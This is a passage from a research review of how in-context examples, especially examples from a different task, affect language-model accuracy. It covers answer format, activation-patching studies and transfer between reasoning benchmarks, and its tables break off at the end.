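| No examples | 34.0 | 6.0 | 352 |
| Working written out in sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 | 374 |
| Equations only | 17.0 | 1.6 | 99 |
| Question and answer only | 9.2 | 0.2 | 41 |

The best examples raised the model's score by 2.8 points on problems of the kind it had been trained on. They didn't help on problems beyond its training, although it was still getting 94 percent of those wrong. The shorter examples lowered its score on both kinds of problem, because the model copied their brevity and left out working that it needed.

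This fits the view that examples mostly draw on what a model already has, but the evidence is limited for three reasons. Even on material covered in the model's training, examples produced only 4 percent of the possible improvement, so this model makes poor use of them. Li and colleagues also note that in-context learning may be less pronounced at 5 billion parameters than in the largest models. Finally, it is unclear whether the harder problems came with examples of their own type. The main text describes new examples for every topic, while the appendix mentions handwritten solutions only for the 43 topics up to fifth grade. If the model saw elementary examples before eighth-grade problems, the test measured whether examples of one problem type help with another.

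A different restricted model did manage something that looks new. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, when digital computers did not exist. The researchers gave such models a few random Python programs as examples and tested them on programming problems, with 100 attempts at each. The models solved some of the problems, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

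Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It could also be a lucky edit, given how many attempts the models had. The filter on the training text was also imperfect, since the model can reproduce some details of the Second World War. Still, a model trained on almost no text about programming can apparently use examples to write a little code, as long as the answer is close to something in the prompt.

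### When varied training produces learning

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks allow a stricter test, because the experimenter chooses every task they are trained on. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of hidden-number task as Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, with a list *w* of ten numbers. Such a list can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained each transformer only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested it on arrows all over the sphere, including some pointing almost the opposite way.

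An ideal Bayesian predictor that knows only the training tasks should fail this test. Its estimate of the hidden numbers is an average of possible tasks, weighted by their priors and by how well they fit the examples:

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) p(D | w) dw / ∫ p(w) p(D | w) dw

Outside the training region p(w) is zero, so tasks there contribute nothing, however well they fit.

When the training region reached only a modest angle, the transformers performed well inside it and badly outside. Once the angle passed about 120 degrees, they performed about equally well everywhere, including on arrows at least 50 degrees from any in training. By then they had learned something close to a general procedure, and they did nearly as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for estimating such numbers from data.

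In ten dimensions, a region reaching 120 degrees covers about 94 percent of the sphere, so the transformers that generalised fully had been trained on a region containing most of the possible directions. But transformers already beat the Bayesian predictor on distant tasks when the region reached 45 degrees, which covers less than 1 percent of the sphere.

The general procedure works less well when examples are few. Least squares needs ten examples to determine ten numbers, and one example leaves nine degrees of freedom. The transformers with narrow training beat it on short prompts because their predictions relied on the task being of a familiar kind. A model therefore needs several examples to learn a truly new task of this sort, but can recognise an old one from fewer.

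Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same trade-off and traced it to different circuits. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of *K* sets of rules, each giving the probability of one symbol following another. With few sets, the network stored them all and used the sequence to identify the right one. With many sets, it estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, which takes more context but also worked for sets it had never seen. With an intermediate number, it first learned the general method, then lost it as training continued and identified stored sets instead.

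*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a kernel machine, a simpler kind of learning program, trained on 16 hidden-number tasks. Early in training, its estimate came close to the true task even when that task was new. Later, the estimate moved towards the nearest of the 16 training tasks, which is the best strategy for the training data because it contains no other tasks.

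All the new tasks in these experiments belonged to the same family as the training tasks. Wang and colleagues tested a task outside the training family. They trained one small transformer only on weighted sums of the inputs, then showed it examples in which the output was a weighted sum of the squared inputs. Even with many examples, its predictions were only about as good as those of a weighted sum of the unsquared inputs fitted to the same data.

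## What happens when the example comes from a different task

Brown and colleagues tested only examples from the same task as the question. In 2024 Chatterjee and colleagues tested 50 pairings of different tasks. They took single examples from ten source tasks, including reading comprehension, film reviews and tagging each word of a sentence with its part of speech, and tried each source on five target tasks. Four targets were multiple-choice tests, two on science, one on medicine and one on social situations. The fifth was to judge whether a sentence of financial news was positive, negative or neutral.

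Each prompt defined the source task, gave one solved example of it, defined the target task and then asked the test question. These are the averages over all 50 pairs:

| Model | No example (%) | Cross-task example (%) | Gain (points) | Relative increase | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4 | 38.1 | +19.7 | 107% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | 47.5 | 56.4 | +8.9 | 18.6% | 17% |
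| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 69.8 | 72.0 | +2.2 | 3.2% | 7% |

The headline 107 percent is a relative increase, and it looks so large because the starting score was very low. The example also didn't produce the whole gain. When Chatterjee and colleagues left out the definition of the source task, Llama-2-7B averaged 33.8 percent, so about a fifth of its gain depended on that definition.

### A starting score below guessing

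Without an example, Llama-2-7B scored 4.6 percent on ARC-Challenge, a test of hard school science questions, and 4.2 percent on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Both tests offer four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. As with GPT-3's zeros on WiC, most of Llama's answers were probably not among the permitted options. Each of the ten kinds of cross-task example raised the MedMCQA score, to between 23.0 and 33.0 percent, mostly about the level of guessing.

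In an appendix, Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the experiment but made the model pick the most probable of the permitted answers. The average gain disappears:

| Target | Free answer, no example (%) | Free answer, mean of ten sources (%) | Permitted answers only, no example (%) | Permitted answers only, mean of ten sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 4.6 | 37.0 | 38.8 | 38.0 |
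| SciQ (science) | 8.0 | 45.7 | 59.6 | 43.7 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4.2 | 27.3 | 26.0 | 28.2 |
| Social-i-QA (social situations) | 41.1 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 42.6 |
| Financial news | 34.1 | 38.8 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| Average | 18.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 | 41.3 |

When the model could give only permitted answers, 28 of the 50 pairs showed a gain and 22 a loss. On SciQ, an example from a test of everyday common sense raised accuracy from 59.6 to 65.6 percent, while an example with two Quora questions, labelled as duplicates or not, lowered it to 27.2 percent. Most of the apparent transfer to the science and medical tests therefore came from the model learning to answer with a letter.

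Financial news is the exception. When Llama-2-7B had to choose a permitted label, all ten sources raised its accuracy on financial news, by an average of 18 points. Financial news also accounts for all of GPT-3.5's average gain, since that model improved by 16 points on it and got worse by an average of 1.2 points on the other four targets. It is unclear why financial news benefited so much.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. They describe its gain as smaller than the original model's, but its average accuracy over the same 50 pairs fell from 54.0 percent without an example to 49.5 percent with one.

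### Tagged words, random examples and extra examples

Examples from the two word-tagging tasks did the most harm. An example of part-of-speech tagging cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on financial news from 34.1 to 1.4 percent, and Llama-2-13B's from 65.4 to 2.2 percent. The models had some ability to classify sentiment, but they continued tagging words instead. Asked for the sentiment of a sentence about rising sales, the 13B model wrote "NNP CD NNP CD", the codes for proper nouns and numbers. When Llama-2-7B could choose only among the three sentiment labels, the same kind of example raised its accuracy by 14 points.

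The choice of example within a source mattered as much as the choice of source. With the common-sense test as the source, Llama-2-7B scored between 33.0 and 65.6 percent on the four multiple-choice targets when given the examples closest in meaning to each test question. It scored zero on all four when given random examples from the same source. A user who adds whatever solved problem is at hand is effectively choosing at random.

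Extra examples from another task didn't help. Llama-2-7B averaged 47.8 percent with four examples from each target's best source and 51.3 percent with one, although picking the best source after seeing the scores inflates the second figure. Mixing four different sources did no better. By contrast, when Hagendorff and colleagues used examples of the same type, accuracy on the bat-and-ball problems kept rising up to about thirty examples.

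In one of the 50 cross-task pairs, the two tasks are effectively the same. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain the easy and hard questions from one collection of science exams, and the prompts defined both tasks in the same words. Unsurprisingly, ARC-Easy was among the best sources for ARC-Challenge.

### Transfer between six reasoning tests

A newer grid of source and target tasks avoids some of these problems. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, used six reasoning tests. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. ProntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO ask whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Logical Deduction is a multiple-choice test of deductive reasoning, and AR-LSAT has analytical puzzles from the American law school admission test. Examples came from every test except AR-LSAT, which was used only as a target, so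 the grid has 25 pairs of source and target.

Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to think step by step and specified the exact line on which to put its final answer. An example therefore had less to convey about the output format than in the earlier study. The following gains, in percentage points, are for Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, with examples that a separate program picked for their similarity in meaning to the test question:

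| Examples from | ProntoQA | FOLIO | ProofWriter | Logical Deduction | AR-LSAT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | – | +5.9 | +5.2 | +10.3 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| FOLIO | +0.6 | – | +5.8 | +8.3 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| ProofWriter | +1.4 | +7.4 | – | +12.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Logical Deduction | +0.8 | +2.5 | +2.8 | – | +3.9 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +8.3 | −0.9 | – |
| *Accuracy without examples (%)* | *98* | *71* | *76–77* | *78–79* | *35–40* | *93* |

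ProofWriter examples raised accuracy on Logical Deduction from 77.7 to 90.0 percent, removing 55 percent of the errors. They raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 points out of a possible 6.8, removing 6 percent of the errors. The high starting score on GSM8K therefore explains only part of the difference. Maths problems also helped with Logical Deduction, but not the other way round.

Liu and colleagues tried one, two, three and four examples per prompt, and most entries in the grid match the best of the four scores, so the grid does not show the effect of a single example. The 90.0 percent came from three ProofWriter examples. One example gave 87.3 percent, which is still a gain of 9.6 points and 43 percent of the headroom. On AR-LSAT, the model scored 40.0 percent with no examples and 43.9 percent with four Logical Deduction examples, but only 37.4 percent with one. Taking the best of four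 scores also builds some luck into every entry.

The starting scores are also inconsistent. A prompt without examples has no source, so accuracy without examples should be the same in every row of a column, but on AR-LSAT it is 34.8 percent in the FOLIO row and between 39.6 and 40.0 percent in the others. With FOLIO examples, the model scored 37.0 percent, which is a gain of 2.2 points over the first figure but would be a loss of about 3 points against the others. Differences of two or three points in this grid are therefore too small to interpret. The Logical Deduction column is much more convincing because examples from all four sources raised accuracy by at least 8 points.

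Examples from a different task hurt smaller models more often. With the same method of choosing examples, they lowered scores in 13 of the 25 directions for Gemma3-4B, 10 for Gemma3-12B and 5 for Gemma3-27B. Maths examples lowered the 4B model's scores by about 6 points on both ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Liu and colleagues infer that a model has to reach a certain size before it can use examples from other domains. Across all their models, though, the correlation between size and a steady benefit from more examples was only 0.21, which looks more like a weak tendency than a threshold.

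The small model's accuracy also depended on how the examples were chosen. One method, BM25, ranks examples by the words they share with the test question and gives rare words more weight. Logical Deduction examples picked by BM25 lowered Gemma3-4B's accuracy on ProntoQA from 93.0 to 65.4 percent, while those picked for similar meaning lowered it by only 2.4 points. Five Llama and Qwen models showed no such gap, averaging 66.7 and 66.6 percent with the two methods.

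### The case for shared reasoning structure

Liu and colleagues argue that models carry over the structure of the reasoning from the example. A proof and an ordering puzzle may both require the model to link one fact to a second and the second to a third. In one of their cases, Gemma3-27B skipped a link without an example, but included it after seeing a problem from another test with the same chain.

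To check this more widely, Liu and colleagues collected the problems that the model got wrong without examples and right with them. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3, sort these problems and their examples into four shapes of reasoning, such as a single chain or a fork. The results are hard to interpret because both methods of choosing examples mostly returned the same few shapes, so many matches would occur by chance. The analysis also covers only problems where the examples worked, and it does not compare the chosen examples with ones picked at random.

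Their full results contain a comparison that bears on the claim more directly. With a single example, Gemma3-27B scored as follows on Logical Deduction:

| Example from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical Deduction itself | 88.0 |
| ProofWriter | 87.3 |
| FOLIO | 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.0 |
| ProntoQA | 83.3 |
| No example | 78–79 |

A school maths problem helped nearly as much as a problem from the test itself. Perhaps all these examples share the right structure, since the search picked them separately for each question. A simpler possibility is that any carefully worked solution makes this model reason more carefully. ProntoQA is weak evidence against the structural explanation, because its problems are chains of deductions, yet its examples helped least.

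The structural account also makes the term "cross-type" harder to apply. If a ProofWriter example helps because it needs the same chain of inferences as the test item, then it is strictly a same-type example from a different dataset. The gain would show that the model can use an example with different wording, but not that an example of one task type helps with another.

Some of the same researchers tried to find structurally similar examples by looking inside the model. In *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons, the individual numbers in a model's internal state, that behave alike on maths and logic problems. For each test question, they then picked two examples from the other domain that put these neurons in a similar state. Across nine models, average accuracy rose by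 0.4 to 2.0 points over prompts without examples, a gain they call modest.

Nearly all of the improvement came from using maths examples on FOLIO, which raised accuracy in all nine models by between 0.5 and 7.0 points. FOLIO examples changed accuracy on maths by between −1.4 and +1.3 points, though most of the models already scored above 90 percent on maths.

As a control, Yan and colleagues replaced the chosen neurons with random ones in four of the models. This lowered accuracy on FOLIO by 1.5 to 3.3 points, so the choice of neurons made some difference. But examples found with random neurons still beat no examples in three of the four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they raised accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 6.4 for examples found with the chosen neurons. Two problems that resemble each other across the full set of neurons will usually resemble each other on a random subset too, so using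 random neurons to find examples is different from picking examples at random.

The published formula for choosing neurons can't be exactly what the researchers used. It requires a neuron's average activity in both domains to be above the joint average by some margin, or below it in both. The joint average always lies between the two domain averages, so no neuron could qualify.

### Biology questions before maths problems

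A more direct test of relevance is to use examples that plainly have nothing to do with the problem. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, started from an existing method in which a model first invents and solves a few problems similar to the one it faces, then solves the real one. They changed the instruction so that the model invented unrelated problems instead. The prompts asked for five examples on GSM8K and three on the other tests, and the main model was GPT-3.5 Turbo:

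| Examples the model wrote for itself | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the problem | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random, same kind of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, different kind of problem | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

MATH contains harder maths problems than GSM8K, and the BIG-Bench Hard tasks cover logic, the order of events and sorting words. On both maths tests, similar maths problems were the worst examples, and biology questions such as how photosynthesis works helped more or hurt less. On the other tasks, relevant examples worked better, but scores with biology examples were within 1.5 points of scores with relevant ones.

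Qin and colleagues found a likely reason when they checked 50 of the invented MATH examples of each kind by hand. The model had solved 86 percent of the random maths problems correctly but only 62 percent of the relevant ones, which tended to be harder. They concluded that the accuracy of the examples matters and their relevance does not.

Their follow-up experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They replaced the answers in the invented examples with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct, and put the examples in the prompt in the ordinary way. On GSM8K, relevant and random maths examples then did about equally well, at 75.2 and 75.6 percent. On MATH, the harder test, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 44.4 percent with relevant examples but only from 39.2 to 40.0 percent with random ones, leaving a gap of 4.4 points. Some of that gap may have come from GPT-4, whose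 better answers to closely related problems could have helped the weaker model directly.

Qin and colleagues also tested fixed sets of five examples whose answers they had checked themselves, using the same set for every test question. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77.9 percent with biology examples and 75.7 percent with maths examples. Llama-3-8B also did better with the biology examples, scoring 76.8 percent against 75.8. On MATH, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with the maths examples, scoring 36.8 percent against 34.9.

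The study has no condition without examples, so it can't show that biology questions help a model solve a maths problem. They may have no effect. The study does show that a gain from cross-task examples is weak evidence for shared structure until someone runs the same test with unrelated examples. Liu and colleagues' grid still lacks that comparison.

### Near and far analogies

Psychologists have long distinguished near analogies, in which the two situations come from similar domains, from far analogies, in which they work alike but come from very different domains. According to the survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), people generally find near analogies easier, but far ones do more to encourage new ways of solving problems. An example from another task can teach a language model a procedure only if the model recognises a far analogy.

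Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, tested whether models can do this with short stories. Each of the 1,096 items has a main story and two others, one of which illustrates the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain". The model has to pick that one. In a near analogy, the matching story also has similar characters, places or events. In a far analogy it does not, and the wrong story may resemble the main one more closely. Guessing would score 50 percent. Without examples, the results were:

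| Matching story | Wrong story | GPT-4 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar on the surface | Different | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| Similar on the surface | Similar | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Different | Different | 57.1 | 96.8 |
| Different | Similar | 29.1 | 91.4 |

In the last row, GPT-4 chose the wrong story that looked right about 70 percent of the time, but earlier results were better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test with 18 far analogies between stories, on which GPT-3 and GPT-4 scored well above 50 percent, though below people. Much of the difference could come from how tempting the wrong story is, since GPT-4 also did better than guessing on the far analogies in ARN when the wrong story had little in common with the main one.

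Sourati and colleagues then put two, four or six solved items in the prompt, chosen at random from the near and far analogies. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gained close to 10 points on the far analogies but did considerably worse on the near ones. GPT-4's scores changed in the same directions, but by less. The examples may not have improved the models' grasp of proverbs, because simply making a model less likely to choose the similar-looking story would also raise its scores on far analogies and lower them on near ones.

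Newer models still do much worse than people on *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark from October that tests how well models transfer ideas from real-world concepts and physical phenomena to abstract symbols.

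## Answer format: the part of an example that crosses tasks most easily

Examples from other tasks helped Llama-2-7B with science and medical questions mainly by getting it to answer with a letter. The subject of the example hardly matters for this, because tasks that need different knowledge often share an output template, which is the form an answer takes, such as a letter, a number or a single word.

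### Measuring the format gain

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the gain from examples comes from format. They gave four models nine classification tasks, with five examples or none, and sorted the answers into three groups. Some answers were permitted labels in a wording that the scoring program accepted. Others were permitted labels in a wording it missed, such as "none-entailment". The rest were not permitted labels at all, such as "neutral" when the only choices were positive and negative. Long and colleagues then compared the answers to each question with and without examples. With invented numbers for 100 questions, the calculation looks like this:

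| Answer without examples → with examples | Questions | Right without | Right with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted → accepted | 60 | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| Wording missed → accepted | 10 | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Not a permitted label → accepted | 30 | 0 | 22 | +22 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 80 | +35 |

In this case, 30 of the 35 points come from questions that the model had first answered in an unusable form.

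In the real tests, the examples' effect on format helped every model on every task. When an answer was in an accepted form both with and without examples, the examples corrected many wrong answers but made about as many correct ones wrong, and on every dataset at least one model lost accuracy this way. Examples with wrong labels fixed the format about as well as correct ones, which helps explain why random labels did so little harm in earlier experiments.

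This method probably overstates the role of format. If a model's first answer was unusable and its second was right, the whole improvement counts as an effect of format, even if the example also helped the model choose between the labels. Lucky guesses are counted the same way, and with two permitted labels, guessing on the 30 questions in the third row would get about 15 right.

Examples also affect the style of longer answers. When GPT-3 summarised chat conversations, five examples raised its score for word overlap with human summaries from 26.4 to 32.3. When Long and colleagues rewrote the example summaries in more formal language, keeping their meaning, the score fell to 27.6. Most of the original gain therefore came from matching the style of the human summaries.

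### Separating format from problem-solving

The simplest control is to describe the format in the instruction, so that the model has this information even without examples. When Long and colleagues listed the permitted labels in the instruction, three of the four models improved about as much as they had with examples. Adding examples to that instruction then helped little.

Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, found the same with questions about a passage of text. Chat models often opened their answers with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that", which automatic scoring handles badly. With an instruction about format and no examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher than they had with four examples and the original instruction. The format instruction also made the examples' content less important. These are GPT-4's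 scores on XQuAD, one of the question-answering tests, with four examples:

| Instruction | Correct answers in the examples | Random answers in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| With format described | 79.3 | 79.8 |

Some models need an example even when the instruction describes the format. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, a 2026 study of models that process speech, Phi-4-Multimodal followed an explicit format instruction in 60 percent of its answers without an example and 99 percent with one. Qwen2-Audio followed the format in only 57 percent of its answers, even with several examples. Performance on the speech tasks themselves did not improve by a comparable amount. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 text models on simple instructions about how to label an answer. Three examples helped 15 of them, but the improvement was not statistically significant when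 the labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals.

Another control is to accept a correct answer in any form. In one test by Chatterjee and colleagues, Llama-2-13B saw a true-or-false example and then a science question with four lettered options. It answered "fluorescence", the text of the correct option, D, but the scoring counted this as wrong because it wasn't a letter. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) avoids such errors by accepting other forms too, such as an option's text without its letter.

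Researchers can also ask the model for its final answer in a separate step, but the wording of that request matters. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tried two wordings on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without examples, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7 percent with a request tailored to the answer format and 54.3 percent with the plain words "The answer is". Even the higher score was only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

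A third control uses an example with the right form but the wrong task. Kojima and colleagues placed multiple-choice questions about common sense, with written working, before maths problems from AQUA-RAT, which are also multiple-choice, and MultiArith, which require a number as the answer.

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Common-sense examples | 31.9 | 27.0 |
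| Examples from the same task | 39.0 | 88.2 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |

On AQUA-RAT, where the answer formats matched, the common-sense examples gave 57 percent of the gain that same-task examples gave. On MultiArith they gave only 13 percent. Kojima and colleagues took this as evidence that models mostly use examples to infer the format. But the gain from common-sense examples was nearly the same on both, 9.5 points on AQUA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith. The percentages differ because same-task examples helped much more on MultiArith. The common-sense examples also showed written working, which may explain both gains, so examples that gave only the answer would have been a cleaner control.

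The layout of the examples can matter as much as the form of their answers. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave small models the same two solved science questions in different layouts. Llama-3.2-3B scored 88.3 percent without examples, 78.2 percent with the examples in the same block of text as the test question, and 89.5 percent with them as earlier turns of a conversation. The examples were the same in both layouts, so their content can't have caused the drop.

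### Replacing the examples inside a model

These controls compare a model's answers. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, instead changed the model's internal state to find out where it stores the task that the examples show. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and worked like this:

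1. Give the model ten prompts, each with five examples of a source task, such as "river → RIVER". Save the activations of the example tokens at layer 8 and average them across the prompts.
2. Give it a prompt for a target task, such as repeating a word. This has five examples like "stone → stone stone", followed by a new word, "garden".
3. At layer 8, overwrite the activations of the target examples with the saved averages, then let the model finish its computation.
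4. Check the answer. "GARDEN" counts as transfer because it follows the source task, although the text of the prompt shows only the target task. "garden garden" means that the target task survived.

In 50 trials with this pair of tasks, the results were:

| Activations replaced | Transfer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All example tokens | 96% | 87–99% |
| Answer tokens only | 94% | 84–98% |
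| Input tokens only | 0% | 0–7% |

Replacing the activations of the last example alone had no effect, nor did replacing a single token at any layer. Across three pairs of tasks that transferred well, replacing ten of the roughly 19 answer tokens gave 10 percent transfer, while replacing all of them gave 90 percent. With the capitals and repeated words, transfer also fell at later layers, to 30 percent at layer 12 and 10 percent at layer 16, perhaps because the model had by then passed the information on to the test question.

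The result for the input tokens doesn't mean the model ignores inputs. The model processes text from left to right, so at "river" in the first example it hasn't yet reached "RIVER". The activations at "RIVER" can combine information about both words, including how they relate.

### Why most pairs of tasks did not transfer

Cheng and Zhang tested all 56 pairings of eight tasks, with ten trials for each. Only seven pairs reached 50 percent transfer, and 43 showed none. All seven involved capitalising a word, repeating it, counting its letters or doubling a number. Tasks that depended on meaning, such as judging sentiment or finding antonyms, rarely transferred.

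Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations mainly encode output templates rather than abstract rules. Their best evidence comes from tasks that share an operation but differ in format. Capitalising a word did not transfer to capitalising it and adding a full stop, nor did counting letters with a digit ("5") transfer to counting them with a word ("five"). But repeating a word with a space between the copies transferred to repeating it with a comma in 90 percent of trials.

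What makes two templates compatible is less clear. Transfer occurred between "GARDEN" and "garden garden" but not between "GARDEN" and "GARDEN.", even though the latter two look more alike. Cheng and Zhang suggest that the answers need the same number of tokens, but in their own check, transfer was 90 percent for a pair with different average token counts and at most 10 percent for two pairs with matching counts.

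The scoring may also explain part of the pattern. An answer counts as transfer only if it is correct under the source task, and some source tasks make no sense for the target's inputs. The word "garden" cannot be doubled, for example, so it is unsurprising that the doubling task never transferred to any other. Capitalising "23" leaves it unchanged, so the 100 percent transfer from capitalising to doubling may mean only that the model copied the number.

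The evidence is also limited to simple tasks and four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Transfer from capitalising to repeating was 90 percent in two models, 60 percent in another and 40 percent in the fourth. With only ten trials, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 percent.

### The kind of answer and the particular answer

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) draws a different distinction, between the category of answer that the examples call for and the particular answer that goes with an input. If the examples pair people with sports, including "Tim → basketball", the category, which Kim calls the task schema, is sports. The binding is the link between Tim and basketball.

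To move the category, Kim ran a prompt that paired names with foods and saved part of a late layer's activations at the last token. Inserting them at the same place in a prompt about sports made food words more likely in every trial. To move a binding, Kim used two prompts about sports, one that paired Tim with basketball and one that paired him with tennis. Replacing the tennis prompt's activations at the last token with those from the basketball prompt made "basketball" the model's top answer in 62 percent of trials.

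These percentages are not directly comparable because the first test required only a shift in probability towards a whole category, while the second required one exact word to become the top answer. Kim also gives conflicting accounts of when bindings fail. In the text, Kim says bindings transfer less often when the model already has a strong expectation about the answer, but one set of results shows 83 percent success with strong expectations and 42 percent with weak ones.

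Both studies suggest that general information about the expected answer can move from one prompt to another. They tested different tokens, which may explain why they seem to disagree about where that information is. Kim changed only the last token before the answer. Cheng and Zhang tested the last example token, a separator and the first token of the test question, and found that no single token was enough. By the late layers, the token Kim changed may contain the necessary information from all the examples. The task vectors described earlier also came from the last token.

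The studies differ more clearly on what transfers. Foods and sports can both be single words, so a shift between them changes the meaning of the answer but not its form. In the other study, tasks that depended on meaning rarely transferred to different tasks, but they did transfer between versions of the same task. When the prompt's examples used the labels "good" and "bad", activations from a version with "positive" and "negative" made the model answer with "positive" and "negative" in every trial. Perhaps the set of likely answers transfers easily, whether the answers share a form or a meaning.

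### Answering with the wrong task's labels

A model that copies its answer format from an example can copy the wrong one, as the Llama-2 models did when they answered questions about financial sentiment with word tags. In another case from Chatterjee and colleagues, the example's answer was seven Os in a row, each marking a word that is not a name. The 13B model was asked for the sentiment of a sentence and wrote "NNNNNN". The correct label was "neutral", and Chatterjee and colleagues think the model repeated the label's first letter. If so, it had the right answer but wrote it in the format of the example's task.

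Training models to use examples better can make this problem worse. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained models to infer rules from examples that combined images and answers. Models trained with its proposed method lost more accuracy when given examples of a different rule than when given no examples, because they followed the rule they were shown.

Adding one example of the target task largely fixes the labels. These are scores on financial sentiment, where the cross-task example shows part-of-speech tagging:

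| Model | No example (%) | Tagging example (%) | Tagging and sentiment examples (%) | Sentiment example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.1 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 65.4 | 2.2 | 65.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 50.3 | 70.4 | 75.4 |

The tagging example still did some harm. With both examples, Llama-2-13B scored 21 points lower than with the sentiment example alone.

When no solved example of the target task is available, a model can make its own. Chatterjee and colleagues took eight unsolved questions from each target task and had the model answer them after examples from each of the ten source tasks. They paired each question with its most common answer and used the pairs as examples of the target task. Llama-2-7B then averaged 48.5 percent across the five targets, about the same as the 47.6 percent it scored with correct answers in the examples. When the model had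 answered the eight questions without any examples, the average was 26.9 percent. On SciQ, one of the science tests, the score fell from 64.6 to 3.3 percent, probably because many of the answers it copied were not in the required form.

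## When a correct example lowers accuracy

An example with a correct answer in the right format can still mislead a model if it fits two rules and the model follows the one that fails on the test question. On the east shore of a lake, the lake is to your west, but on the east shore of an island, the sea is to your east. A model given only a lake example might always answer with the opposite of the side named in the question, which is wrong for islands.

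Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, tested this with Gemma 3 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Their questions came from a benchmark that Cohn and Blackwell (2024) introduced in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*. The benchmark has six templates with 960 questions each. The questions vary the directions, the person and the way of travelling, from walking to unicycling.

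### Six templates and two rules

| Template | Question, shortened | Opposite of the side named | Where the object lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walking south along the east shore of a lake: where is the lake? | West | West |
| 2 | The same, then turning back: where is the lake? | West | West |
| 3 | Walking south along the east side of a park: where is the bandstand in the centre? | West | West |
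| 4 | Walking east along the south side of a road: where is the road? | North | North |
| 5 | Walking south along the east shore of an island: where is the sea? | West | East |
| 6 | The same, then turning back: where is the sea? | West | East |

The last column is correct. Turning back makes no difference, because it changes which way the walker faces but not where the water is. The two rules agree on templates 1 to 4, so you can't tell which rule is right from any number of lake examples, only from the island questions.

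Andreakis and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on template 1 and tested it on the other five. It scored nearly 100 percent on templates 2 to 4 and zero on templates 5 and 6, where it gave the opposite of the correct answer. Its overall score was 58.7 percent, close to the 60 percent that a model would score by always answering with the opposite side, so it had learned almost exactly that rule.

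They then fine-tuned the model on lakes, parks and islands together (templates 1, 3 and 5). It scored 75 percent on template 6, but its score on the road questions fell from nearly perfect to 14 percent. Andreakis and colleagues conclude that the model had earlier succeeded on roads only because the opposite rule happened to give the right answers, and that training on islands taught it not to apply that rule everywhere. When the model was trained on every template except the road questions, it scored 100 percent on the road questions, probably because the park questions also contain the phrase "side of". Each of these results comes from a single training run.

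### The same examples in a prompt

Putting template 1 questions in the prompt instead worked very differently. These are the scores on templates 2 to 6:

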